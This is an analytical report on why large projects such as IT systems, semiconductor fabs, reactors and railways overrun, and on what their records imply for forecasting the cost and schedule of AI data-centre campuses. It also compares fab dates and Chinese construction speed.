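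A cap on spending makes the mean finite even if α is 0.92. If every sponsor stops paying at ten times the threshold m, the average cost of the projects in the tail is about 3.5m. If sponsors hold out until a hundred times the threshold, it is about 6.6m. With α = 2 the cap would hardly matter, as the average would be 1.9m with the lower cap and 1.99m with the higher one. So under the estimate with the fattest tail, the expected loss depends heavily on how soon sponsors stop paying. Budzier and Flyvbjerg warn that sponsors are slow to stop, because managers who have already spent a lot tend to keep spending. A half-finished campus may be easier to abandon than half-finished software, since other companies can use the servers and the grid connection.

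### Extreme delays

In IT, as with dams, extreme costs don't imply equally extreme delays. *Double Whammy* gives both averages for the same groups of projects.

| Group | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,471 projects | 27% | 55% |
| Projects over budget | 70% | 60% |
| Black swans | 197% | 68% |

The black swans overran their budgets by seven times the general average, but their schedule overruns were only slightly longer than those of other projects. This would be expected if troubled projects hire more people and replace more equipment, which adds cost faster than it adds months. The researchers picked these groups by cost, so the most delayed projects may be a different set that the table does not show.

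The 2022 paper analyzes schedule data for 962 projects. The density exponent was 3.3 for projects that took more than 8% longer than planned, which makes the tail index 2.3. At that index, 24% of those late projects take more than twice their planned time, and 3% take more than five times. The cost index was almost the same, 2.2, when measured from the budget itself. The 1.3 index for cost applies only to projects that cost more than twice their budget, where the tail is fatter. The researchers found no sign that the schedule tail also gets fatter further out, but they had schedule data for far fewer projects.

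*Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023) argues that construction delays can be as extreme as the worst IT cost overruns. It uses 118 construction schedules, each with at least 1,000 activities, and a statistical model of how late individual activities run. For long delays, its formula makes the chance of exceeding a delay of z proportional to 1/z, which is a tail index of 1 and implies an infinite mean. But the model's predictions are hard to believe. Under the model, one schedule has a 95% chance of finishing more than 42 years late, and another has a 95% chance of finishing more than 13 years late, while even nuclear plants average delays of about three years. The formula is also an approximation, because the model assumes that activity delays follow a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean, and the longest of any fixed number of such delays has a finite mean too.

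### Does an AI campus count as an IT project?

Data centres are not among the 23 project types. The closest types are IT and buildings, and the IT projects are mostly software. In the 1,471-project sample, 72% were bespoke software and only 8% were IT infrastructure. The most common types in the 2022 sample were systems for managing supply chains, company resources and staff. Projects in that sample were also small, with a median estimate of $0.7 million and a maximum of $594 million, so none started out as a megaproject. The test that found fat tails at every size therefore has little bearing on a campus that costs tens of billions of dollars.

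Programmers writing bespoke software are making something for the first time, often while the customer is still deciding what it should do. A standard server comes from a factory that has already built and tested thousands like it, at a price the buyer agreed in advance. Installing servers should therefore be less risky than writing software, and the 2012 public-sector data weakly support this, with black swans making up 14% of IT infrastructure projects and 18% of bespoke software projects. But if infrastructure made up about 8% of that sample too, the 14% represents only about 15 of 108 infrastructure projects, and chance could easily explain the difference.

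Off-the-shelf software had the highest share of black swans in the same data, at 26%. A standard product still has to be connected to other systems. Levi Strauss was installing a standard package from SAP when its largest problems began, and one of them was that Walmart, a major customer, required the new system to work with its own.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think such connections produce the fat tail. They simulated a project with 300 components. About half had no links to others, while one had 75 dependants. In each of 5,000 runs, one component overran and passed the same overrun on to its dependants, which passed it on in turn. The resulting tail had a density exponent of 2.5, near the 2.3 in the real data. The mechanism could therefore work, but the evidence is thin. The simulated tail began at about 29 times the budget, compared with twice the budget in the real data. The researchers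 had also allowed the first component to overrun by up to 280 times its cost.

A campus has both kinds of component. The network has to work as a whole, but if one rack fails, a technician can replace it while the others keep running. This is why repetition should make a campus more predictable. Flyvbjerg and colleagues find much lower risk in project types that repeat a basic module, such as solar farms, although they sorted whole types into two groups and did not measure how modular each project was. But identical racks can share a fault. A leaking coolant connector that would be a small repair in one rack could delay the whole site if it were in every rack.

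There is less room for an extreme overrun in cost. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a 50% overrun is $19 billion. If the servers and networking arrive at the agreed price, land, buildings and utilities would have to account for the whole overrun, and would cost about 2.6 times the $12 billion allowed for them. An overrun of 453% would be $172 billion per gigawatt, and it is hard to see what the extra money would buy. Chip prices could rise, or the owner could switch to a more expensive generation of chips, but the owner could then buy fewer of them.

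So the IT cost tail is a poor reference class for a whole campus, because it fits only the custom software that runs the site, which is a small part of the budget. Records of physical construction are a better match for the buildings and power supply. The IT schedule record is more useful as a check on the last stage, between a finished roof and first operation, for which Epoch allows 150 days. That stage would take 186 days if it overran by 24%, like the typical public-sector IT project, and about 212 days if it overran by 41%, like the typical black swan in that sample.

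## Why large projects overrun

Whether AI campuses will overrun like past dams, railways and software projects depends on what caused those overruns. If public officials lied about costs to win grants, a company spending its own money may do better. If owners tend to pick projects whose estimates are too low, a private company will do the same.

### Optimism and lying

Planners who commit the planning fallacy overlook most of what could go wrong and honestly believe their own dates. Psychologists have confirmed this bias in experiments, but Flyvbjerg points out that most of these used simple tasks outside professional settings. When his team asked forecasters why their transport forecasts had been wrong, the forecasters did not name optimism as a main cause. That is weak evidence against optimism as a cause, since people may not notice their own.

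In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that neither honest error nor optimism could explain their data. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost about equally often, but nearly nine in ten of the transport projects they studied had gone over budget. Professionals should also learn from their mistakes, yet overruns showed no sign of shrinking over 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters had deliberately understated costs to get projects approved, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation.

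The most direct evidence for this comes from interviews. Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, spoke to people who had worked on US transit forecasts, many of whom told him they had needed to "cook" the numbers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote his account of a planner who repeatedly lowered the costs and raised the passenger numbers for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. A planner interviewed for a 2004 British study said, "You will often as a planner know the real costs", but added that politicians knew high costs would hurt their chances of national funding.

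These interviews show that some planners lie, but not how many. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. The argument from learning is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers knew the year of decision for only 111 of the 258 projects, and the sample varied so much that a trend could have gone undetected. They did not claim final proof, and by 2018 Flyvbjerg's team was calling delusion and deception complementary explanations.

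### Choosing the luckiest estimate

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that the argument from one-sided errors fails, because estimates can be right on average across all proposed projects and still be too low for the ones owners choose to build.

Suppose two projects would each cost 100. For each one, an honest but imprecise estimator says either 80 or 120, with equal chance. The owner builds the project with the lower estimate, or picks at random if the estimates are equal. The four possible pairs of estimates are equally likely.

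| Estimate for project A | Estimate for project B | Estimate for the project built | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 25% |
| 80 | 120 | 80 | 25% |
| 120 | 80 | 80 | 25% |
| 120 | 120 | 120 | −17% |

The average overrun is 14.6%, and three out of four projects go over budget, even though nobody was optimistic or dishonest. Choosing the project with the lower estimate accounts for 10.4 percentage points of the overrun. The other 4.2 would occur even if the owner ignored the estimates, because a project that costs 100 is 25% over an estimate of 80 but only 17% under an estimate of 120. With three candidates instead of two, the average overrun rises to 19.8%, because at least one estimate is more likely to be too low.

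Eliasson and Fosgerau simulated the effect of selection on cost overruns, using 461 road and rail projects that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan. They treated the official figures as the true costs and benefits, added random errors that averaged zero, and picked the 100 projects with the best apparent ratio of benefits to costs. The chosen projects cost about 15% more than estimated when the errors had a standard deviation of 30%, and about 30% more when it was 50%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from 0% to 50%, so selection alone could produce overruns of the usual size.

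This shows only what could happen, because the researchers assumed the size of the errors rather than measuring it. The effect also shrinks when the best candidates are much better than the rest, because luck then seldom affects which ones are chosen. The researchers accept that promoters sometimes lie, and claim only that average overruns don't prove it.

Selection also partly answers the puzzle about learning. An estimator who is right on average across all proposals has no bias to correct, even though the projects that go ahead overrun on average. But over 70 years, better methods should have reduced the random errors, and therefore the overruns. If overruns really did stay constant, either the methods failed to improve or selection isn't the whole explanation.

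The difference between roads and railways is also consistent with both lying and selection. In the 2002 data, rail projects overran by 45% on average and roads by 20%. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl speculated that funding rules might be part of the reason, since American states receive most highway money by formula, while promoters of large rail projects more often have to win a vote. Competition for funding would give promoters a reason to lie, but it would also make selection more severe.

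### Changes of scope and early commitment

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui put more weight on complexity and changes of scope. Planners often change a project after the first estimate, as they learn more about the site and what people want. The Blue Line light railway in Los Angeles, for example, cost more than originally planned partly because the project grew to include safer crossings, better pavements and new fences.

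Flyvbjerg's team replies that scope changes, geology and bad weather are causes but not root causes, because planners know these things happen and still allow too little for them. Some promoters may also leave safety measures out until after approval to make the project look cheap. Love and colleagues answer that a "compulsion to theorize" leads researchers to see the planning fallacy almost everywhere. Much of this dispute is about what counts as a root cause. In *Toward a systemic view to cost overrun causation in infrastructure projects*, Ahiaga-Dagbui, Love and colleagues urge researchers to stop looking for single causes, which seems sensible.

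Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed 292 Swedish projects through successive national plans. Estimates rose by 28% on average for projects that moved from early to late planning between one plan and the next, while costs rose by only about 7% after the go-ahead for construction. He adjusted for construction prices, which had risen faster than general inflation, so the increases after general inflation were somewhat larger.

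The most common change in cost estimates before construction was close to zero, and a minority of projects with huge increases pulled up the average. This pattern fits better with problems discovered at particular sites, such as bad soil, than with equal optimism among all planners, which would have led to increases on almost every project. Some promoters may also have understated their costs more than others.

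Eliasson himself thinks projects overrun because governments commit to them too early. Swedish projects have to pass three decision points before construction, but the government rarely cancels a project, even when its cost has risen sharply. Landowners and municipalities who know that a project will go ahead can demand extras in return for their cooperation. An AI developer that has announced an opening date may be in a similar position when it negotiates with a town or a utility.

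### One-off designs and hurried planning

Flyvbjerg told Jakobsen and Mortensen that megaprojects go wrong at the start, because decision makers commit before they have planned properly. Even an excellent construction team can't then meet the business case. He recommends building large projects, including data centres, from small modules that crews repeat many times.

Repetition only helps if builders learn from the early projects in time to improve the later ones. Before Denmark began building a group of large new hospitals, Flyvbjerg advised the regions to finish one first and learn from it, but they did not. AI companies face the same problem when they start several campuses at once, since a fault in a shared design may not show up until crews have copied it at the other sites. They could wait for the first campus to open, but the delay might cost them more than the mistakes.

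### Who gains from an early date, and who pays for a late one

Private funding doesn't guarantee honest forecasts. Eurotunnel, which owns the Channel Tunnel, told investors in the prospectus for its 1987 public share offering that 10% was a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. The actual overrun was 80%. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl wrote in 2002 that nobody knew whether private projects did better than public ones. Flyvbjerg now thinks that poor preparation is probably a slightly bigger problem in the public sector, partly because public decision makers have less of their own money at stake and face elections long before a project is finished.

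The incentives of AI builders depend on whether they build for themselves or for tenants.

| | Public project | Cloud company building for itself | New developer building for a tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an optimistic plan can win | Approval and public funding | Board approval and investors' confidence | A lease, loans and a higher share price |
| Who pays if it is late | Mostly taxpayers and users | Mostly the company | The developer, its lenders and the waiting tenant |
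| Relevant experience | Often a first for the city | Many data centres, but few gigawatt campuses | Few data centres or none |

Some leases let the tenant leave if the developer is late. Anthropic can withdraw from a $45 billion agreement with Nscale if Nscale misses its financing or delivery deadlines, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. Nscale, a London company founded in 2024, wants to list its shares at a valuation of $35 billion. It therefore has strong reasons both to finish on time and to promise a date that wins contracts.

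A developer can profit from promising an early completion date even if the tenant can cancel when the project is late. Suppose a new developer has a 10% chance of winning a lease if it promises a realistic date, which it will meet, and a 50% chance if it promises an earlier one. If it wins with the earlier date, it will be late half the time and the tenant will cancel. That still leaves a 25% chance of a completed lease, so the early promise is more profitable on average unless a cancellation costs the developer more than 60% of what a completed lease would earn. If lenders bear part of the loss, the developer has even less reason to be careful.

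Tenants may also choose not to leave, because a replacement developer could take even longer. Cipher, a former cryptocurrency miner building a site in Texas for Anthropic's use, recently renegotiated its lease with Fluidstack, Anthropic's partner. Cipher got more time but agreed to pay the first $359 million of cost overruns, which gives it a good reason to control costs. But tenants can also cause delays. The Hindustan Times article links the new terms at Cipher and another former miner, TeraWulf, partly to design changes by Anthropic and Fluidstack.

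### Established cloud companies and first-time developers

Deliberate understatement probably matters least for an established cloud company that builds for itself. It doesn't need to win a lease, and it pays for expensive chips that sit idle while it waits for power. Its managers may still make their projects look good to the board, and its executives may want to impress investors. A first-time developer needs tenants and loans, so its incentive to promise an early date is much closer to that of a city competing for a grant. These incentives don't prove that any particular developer has lied about a date.

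The planning fallacy also applies more strongly to newcomers. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl rejected optimism as the main cause of overruns when experienced professionals make the estimates, but found it plausible for people making their first or second estimate. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the investment group SoftBank, has never completed a data centre and needs $174 billion to meet its commitments. Nscale had 25,000 advanced AI chips running in August 2026 and plans to run nearly 500,000. Google and Microsoft can consult records of their own earlier buildings, though those records are less useful for a campus many times larger.

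Selection applies to both groups. A cloud company that picks the site with the earliest promised grid connection tends to pick one where the utility was too optimistic. An AI company choosing among developers has the same problem. Suppose each developer needs 30 months, and each honestly estimates either 24 or 36 with equal chance. If the AI company hires the developer that promises to finish first, the campus will open three months late on average with two bidders, and 5.6 months late with five. Eliasson and Fosgerau show that a stricter threshold makes the average disappointment larger, so demanding an earlier date from every bidder won't help. Checking how the bidders arrived at their dates would help, because it reduces the random error.

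Changes of scope and site conditions also cause overruns for both established and new builders. Utility regulators have refused grid connections to some proposed data centres unless the developers supply their own power, and this can happen to an experienced builder as easily as to a new one. An established company can use other sites if this happens, while a newcomer may have only one. Standard buildings should reduce the risk for both, as long as the tenant doesn't change the design and the first few halls work.

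The overrun records of finished projects already include the effects of optimism, lying, selection and scope changes, so a forecaster who starts from them should adjust for one of these causes only where it is likely to be stronger or weaker than it was in the reference class. There is some case for forecasting a smaller overrun than the records show when a cloud company is building a familiar design for itself, and a stronger case for forecasting a larger one when a developer has never finished a data centre and won its lease by promising the earliest date.

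## Planned and actual dates of semiconductor fabs

A finished AI campus can't run without chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced ones. Fabs are also a useful reference class for AI campuses because both are private megaprojects in which the equipment costs more than the building. *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction*, by Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, puts equipment at over 80% of a fab's total cost. Servers and networking make up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus.

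### How long fabs take to build

*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production.

| | Average, 1990–2020 | Average, 2010–2020 | New fabs, 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 584 days | not given | not given |
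| Taiwan | 654 days | 642 days | 27 |
| China | 701 days | 675 days | 95 |
| United States | 736 days (all the Americas) | 918 days | 22 |

Over the whole period, fabs in the Americas took only about five months longer to build than fabs in Japan. Most of the American lag is recent. In the 1990s an American fab took 665 days, not much longer than a Taiwanese one at 610, but in the 2010s it took nine months longer than a Taiwanese one and eight months longer than a Chinese one. TrendForce, a market research firm, gives the US average as 736 days, but American construction had become slower than that by 2020.

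VerWey partly blames permits, but he counts from the start of construction, when a company normally already has its main permits. According to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*, a presidential advisory council found in 2017 that permitting can take 12 to 18 months for larger fabs, and most of that time would be in addition to the 918 days. Permits for chemicals or for operating the plant can still delay work on site, but VerWey's study doesn't measure how often this happens.

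The sample includes only fabs that had begun production by December 2020. It therefore leaves out slow projects started in the last few years of the period, which probably makes the recent averages too low. It also leaves out expansions of existing fabs, which TSMC and Samsung often build. Foreign companies own most of the large advanced fabs in China, so the Chinese figures describe building in China more than building by Chinese chipmakers.

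Newer figures come mainly from Exyte. In a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest, Exyte's Blaschitz said that a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe to go from permitting and design to its first wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs make chips. A fab he cited in Taiwan took about 20 months. These figures don't show that American building has slowed since 2020, because the earlier figure of 918 days is about 30 months, and permitting and design could account for the other eight.

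TSMC may be getting faster at building fabs outside Taiwan. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that one construction phase abroad now takes the company four or five quarters, down from six.

These figures are all durations, so they don't show how reliable planned opening dates are. A builder who is slow but plans for a slow build can still finish on time.

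### What the companies promised

The table below compares each fab's first planned date for starting production with later dates, as of December 2026. Labels such as 3 nm and 2 nm name generations of chip technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations.

| Fab | First promised | Revised to | Actual or expected | Cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first | 2024 | 2025 | Late 2024 (actual) | $12 billion |
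| TSMC Arizona, second | 2026 | 2028, then second half of 2027 | Third quarter of 2027 | Part of $265 billion for the site |
| TSMC Arizona, third | End of the decade | 2028 at the earliest | 2028 to 2030 | Part of $265 billion |
| TSMC Arizona, fourth and fifth | No public date | – | Early construction | Part of $265 billion |
| TSMC Kumamoto, second | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 | $12.2 billion, then $17 billion |
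| Samsung Taylor | Second half of 2024 | 2025, then second half of 2026, then 2027 | 2027 | $17 billion, then $37 billion |
| Intel Ohio, first | Late 2025 | End of 2026, then 2027–28, then 2030–31 | 2030–31 | $20 billion, then over $28 billion (two fabs) |

TSMC's first Arizona fab took longer to build than the average American fab of the 2010s, but its original schedule allowed for this, and production began in the year first planned. In May 2020 TSMC (2020) said it would start production there in 2024. In July 2023 the company moved the date to 2025. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune that TSMC's chairman blamed a shortage of workers who could install equipment in a fab, and said he might fly in engineers from Taiwan. TrendForce listed the fab as a year late, but TSMC began high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024. Construction had begun in April 2021, according to the IET,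 a British engineering institution, so the fab took about three and a half years, a year longer than the American average for the 2010s.

In 2023 TSMC planned to open its second Arizona fab in 2026. It later delayed the opening to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The fab is now about a year behind the 2026 date, though reports describe it as early because it is several months ahead of the 2028 date.

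The third fab could also start before its planned date. 周's *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, published in a Taiwanese investment weekly, reports that it could contribute from 2028 at the earliest, though TSMC's official date is still the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

Most of the cost increases in the table reflect changes in what was being built, not overruns. TSMC's $12 billion was for one fab, while the $265 billion covers a much larger site. Samsung and TSMC's Japanese subsidiary both switched to more advanced chips. The two Ohio estimates are the most comparable, since each is for two fabs. The second is about 40% higher than the first, not adjusted for inflation.

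### Hard to build, or not yet wanted

Intel announced its Ohio site in January 2022 and has since postponed the first fab by about five years, mainly for lack of customers and money. In February 2025, it moved the opening to 2030 or 2031. Its manufacturing chief wrote then that construction would continue more slowly but could speed up "if customer demand warrants", according to ABC News' *Intel again pushes back expected opening for semiconductor plant in central Ohio*. WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) reports that Intel had spent a little over $5 billion there by the end of 2025. When Intel installed the first large roof truss in October 2026, it still hadn't announced a major outside customer for the site. At the time, it was also installing equipment in another new fab in Arizona, which it expects to open by the end of 2028, so it seems able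 to build a fab when it wants one.

Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, was probably delayed for several reasons. TrendForce attributes the first delay to subsidies that hadn't arrived. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) links the most recent one partly to Samsung's decision to make 2 nm chips instead of 4 nm chips. Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025, and CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026) reports that Samsung sped up construction because of Tesla's order. A lack of orders was therefore probably a large part of the earlier delay, though Samsung might have opened the fab sooner if it had stuck to 4 nm.

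Neither explanation fits TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto, Japan, which was delayed by a change of scope. (The first has been in volume production since the end of 2024.) TSMC planned to make 6 to 12 nm chips at the second fab, but in early 2026 it chose 3 nm because of demand for AI. *Taiwan government approves TSMC's 3nm upgrade for second Japan fab* (Tseng and Shih, 2026) reports that TSMC now plans to install the equipment and start production in 2028. Cumhuriyet's *TSMC, yeni fabrikasında 3 nanometre çipler üretecek* gave the earlier date as 2027 and reported that the cost had risen. In exchange for the delay, the owner gets a more valuable fab.

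A forecaster who ignores these differences will get a misleading base rate. Relative to the first promised dates, the delays are roughly zero for TSMC's first Arizona fab, one year each for the second Arizona and second Kumamoto fabs, two and a half years for Taylor and five years for Ohio.

| Fabs included | Average delay |
|---|---|
| All five | 23 months |
| All except Ohio | 14 months |
| All except Ohio and Taylor | 8 months |

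Removing two projects cuts the average by almost two-thirds. The 23 months would be far too pessimistic for a fab whose customers are already waiting. The 8 months would be too optimistic for a fab without any. It is better to estimate the two risks separately:

Expected delay = (1 − p) × B + p × W

Here p is the chance that the owner decides to wait for customers or money, B is the average delay if it builds as fast as it can, and W is the average delay if it waits. If B is 8 months and W is 45 months (the average for Taylor and Ohio), a 40% chance of waiting gives the original expected delay of 23 months. If the forecaster thinks the chance is only 10%, the expected delay is about 12 months.

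Five fabs are too few for a reliable forecast, and four of them haven't opened, so their delays could still grow. The calculation also doesn't distinguish delays caused by local problems from those caused by weak demand. A shortage of electricians in Arizona has little effect on a fab in Japan, but a fall in demand for AI chips would give every chipmaker a reason to wait at the same time.

The CSET averages also don't separate slow construction from deliberate pauses. With only 22 American fabs in the 2010s, a single five-year pause would have added 83 days to the average. Part of the apparent decline in American building speed could therefore come from one or two owners pausing construction.

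### From a finished shell to working chips

TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, about two years before it expects volume production. Epoch AI allows only 150 days for the same stage at a data centre. A satellite image of a completed building is therefore a much weaker sign of imminent output at a fab than at a data centre.

Builders first have to turn much of the shell into a clean room, where filters remove dust that would ruin the chips. Crews then bring in the production machines, called tools. Semiconductor Digest describes a large fab with 2,000 tools and an average of 50 connections per tool for process materials and utilities, or about 100,000 connections. One extreme ultraviolet lithography system, which prints the finest patterns on a chip, ships in 40 freight containers, according to its maker, ASML.

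Tool installation can slip without affecting a fab's official opening date. TweakTown expected tools to arrive at TSMC's second Arizona fab by the end of March 2026 (*TSMC to begin construction on 3rd fab in Arizona in mid-2025*). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July the company planned to start moving them in during the fourth quarter. That was at least six months later than TweakTown had expected, yet TSMC brought the start of production forward that year. Presumably the 2028 date had plenty of slack.

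Once the tools are running, engineers make trial wafers and adjust hundreds of steps until the results are consistent. Customers also have to qualify their designs by checking that the new line makes chips that work as intended. Samsung held a ceremony for the arrival of tools at Taylor in April 2026. In September, CNews expected a trial run by early October, but in November, Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026) gave a December start. Either the trial was delayed or the two outlets counted different steps as the start.

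A fab can be short of usable chips after it opens, because output depends on yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. In April 2026 The Korea Herald's *Samsung's Taylor fab nears production as Tesla adds third chip order* put Samsung's yield for 2 nm chips at 50% to 60% and TSMC's at 80% to 90%. At the midpoints of those ranges, TSMC would get about 55% more working chips from each wafer of the same design. Five months later, CNews reported a yield of about 80% for Samsung. These are industry estimates, and even a good yield on Samsung's existing lines doesn't guarantee the same in Texas. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, treats yield and stable output as the main open question about the Taylor plant.

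### Which supplies are short

An AI chip needs at least three scarce things. The processor comes from a wafer made with leading-edge technology. High-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips, feeds it data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory into one unit, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. The supply of finished AI chips can't exceed what the scarcest of the three allows:

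AI chips = min(processors, packaging capacity, memory stacks / stacks per chip)

If packaging is the limit, a new wafer fab adds nothing to the supply of AI chips until packaging capacity also grows.

Leading-edge wafers and packaging were in short supply in October 2026. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors that the company couldn't meet demand for CoWoS packaging despite greatly expanding capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. Demand for 3 nm chips had also exceeded his expectations, and he took the unusual step of adding capacity after the company had reached its original target.

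Wei said TSMC expects one new 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. The second Arizona fab should add 3 nm capacity in the third quarter of 2027, and the second Kumamoto fab should do so in 2028. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027. It is also converting some 5 nm equipment to make 3 nm chips, which avoids most of the delays described above because it doesn't require a new building.

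TSMC's finance chief promised to work with customers to ensure enough CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, but the company gave no date for when supply would catch up with demand. It began early work on an Arizona packaging plant in 2026. AI processors made in Arizona will have to be packaged elsewhere until that plant or another one nearby can do the job.

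Memory is harder to judge from TSMC's statements, because other companies make it. Each chip is likely to need more of it, since TSMC plans a CoWoS package for 2028 with room for up to 20 memory stacks. If designers double the number of stacks per chip, the same supply of memory is enough for half as many chips. The memory maker SK Hynix may lease part of Intel's Ohio site, according to September 2026 reports relayed in UA.News' *Intel installs first large load-bearing truss at Ohio factory*. Neither company has confirmed this, but a lease would give Intel a reason to build faster.

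TSMC also worries about delays at its customers' sites. A chipmaker that expands to supply data centres without power could end up with fabs nobody needs. Wei said he had sent a team to the United States to check whether cloud companies' data centres were progressing and would have enough electricity, and that the answers were encouraging.

For a single campus, chip delays and construction delays usually overlap. If the building and its power are 12 months late and the chips are 8 months late, the campus opens about 12 months late, not 20. Faster chip production wouldn't make that campus open sooner, but a further delay of more than four months at the fab would delay the opening further.

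## Chinese construction speed

American fabs of the 2010s took eight months longer to build than fabs in China, and China's lead is larger for nuclear reactors and railways. If China builds faster because of how it organises construction, then size alone does not explain long delays. A forecaster would need to know which of China's advantages an AI campus in Texas could share.

### Reactors, power lines and railways

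Nuclear power gives the clearest comparison. Of the 104 reactors that started up worldwide over two decades, 51 were in China, according to pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025). EY's *How China overtook the US in nuclear vitality* reports that Chinese crews now finish a reactor in five to six years, while the two American reactors at Vogtle took 11. Vogtle is the only American site with reactors begun and finished this century, so there is no meaningful American median. The owner of Hinkley Point C in England once planned to open it in 2025 and now expects to open it in 2029 at the earliest.

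Practice with a design seems to explain much of the difference. The world's first AP1000, at Sanmen in China, took almost nine and a half years from the start of construction in April 2009 to commercial operation in September 2018. Vogtle 3, the same model, took a little over ten. The builders at Vogtle could learn from Sanmen, so China may still have had some advantage, but it was much smaller than the usual gap of five years.

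China has since had a lot of practice building reactors. It has had more under construction than any other country for 19 years in a row, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race*. Nine of the eleven reactors begun in 2025 were Chinese, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*. Crews and suppliers can therefore move from one plant to the next. Portfolio-Pplus' *The 15-Year Nuclear Construction Gap* lists 41 approved, unfinished or operating units of the Hualong One, a Chinese design, and gives construction times of 56 to 60 months for the later ones.

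Costs followed a similar path, falling by half in the 2000s and then levelling off. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) credit domestic supply chains, stable regulation, state-backed incentives and good construction management. From the 1990s to 2005, China imported reactors while its own firms did the civil engineering and learned to make the simpler parts. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because China had them all at once. They also took many years to develop, so another country could not copy them in time for a campus due in 2028.

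For power lines, the biggest difference may be in the years before construction. China built the Changji–Guquan line, an ultra-high-voltage line about 3,300 kilometres long, from January 2016 to September 2019. The American SunZia line is about a quarter as long, but 15 years passed before construction, which was planned to take three years. Chinese crews built more line per year, but matching their pace would have saved SunZia at most those three years. The power to settle a route and acquire the land quickly would have saved far more time.

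The most striking single case is the 1,300-kilometre high-speed railway between Beijing and Shanghai. China planned to build it in five years and finished in just over half that time, according to a press report quoted in *Does infrastructure investment lead to economic growth or economic fragility?* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2016). In 2008, the year construction began on the Chinese line, California's voters approved funding for a line between Los Angeles and San Francisco, no part of which has opened. However, Beijing–Shanghai was a national flagship, so officials could give it people and money that an ordinary railway would not get.

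### Speed and punctuality

Ansar and colleagues studied more ordinary Chinese projects, namely 74 roads and 21 conventional railways built between 1984 and 2008 and worth about $65 billion at 2015 prices. The data come from World Bank and Asian Development Bank loan documents, which recorded both the plans and the results. The researchers compared the Chinese projects with transport projects in rich democracies (OECD members).

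| | China | Rich democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Average build time | 4.3 years (median 4.0) | 6.9 years (median 6.0) |
| Average schedule overrun | 5.9% (median 0%) | 42.7% (median 23%) |
| Projects that finished late | About 5 in 10 | About 7 in 10 |

The Chinese projects were both fast and close to schedule, which don't always go together, as TSMC's first Arizona fab showed. Dividing each average build time by one plus the average overrun gives a planned time of about 4.1 years in China and 4.8 years in the democracies. The plans differed by only about nine months, while the average delay was three months in China and more than two years in the democracies. The calculation is rough, since the averages may not cover exactly the same projects, but it suggests that China finished sooner mainly because it kept closer to its plans.

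On average, Chinese railways ran 25% over schedule and roads finished on time. Railways make up more of the Western sample, but giving the Chinese sample the same share of railways would raise its average schedule overrun to only about 9%.

China did no better on cost. Three-quarters of its projects went over budget, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 30.6%, with a median of 18.5%. A comparison with 806 projects in the democracies found no significant difference, and the samples were large enough to show that the two groups were close. If one project were picked at random from each group, either would be about equally likely to have the larger percentage overrun. The researchers call this result preliminary because they could not adjust for the size or year of the projects.

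According to the paper's abstract, China's record in delivering infrastructure is no better than that of rich democracies. This is fair for cost, but the paper's results on time contradict it.

Ansar and colleagues think the most likely reason for the punctuality is that officials and contractors were rewarded for speed and let cost, safety and public consultation suffer. They cite heavy-handed land acquisition and a road death rate more than six times Britain's, though the death rate is weak evidence because it also depends on vehicles, drivers and hospitals. Their explanation fits the combination of punctual schedules and ordinary cost overruns. The other explanation they consider, that Chinese planners were less optimistic, fits less well because cost estimates should then have been better too. Rewards for speed would also fit a remark the paper quotes from the head of a delayed Chinese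 airliner project, who said that safety now mattered more than time. The paper mentions that Chinese reactors were running late by 2014, so the punctuality of the earlier roads may not carry over to newer or more complex projects.

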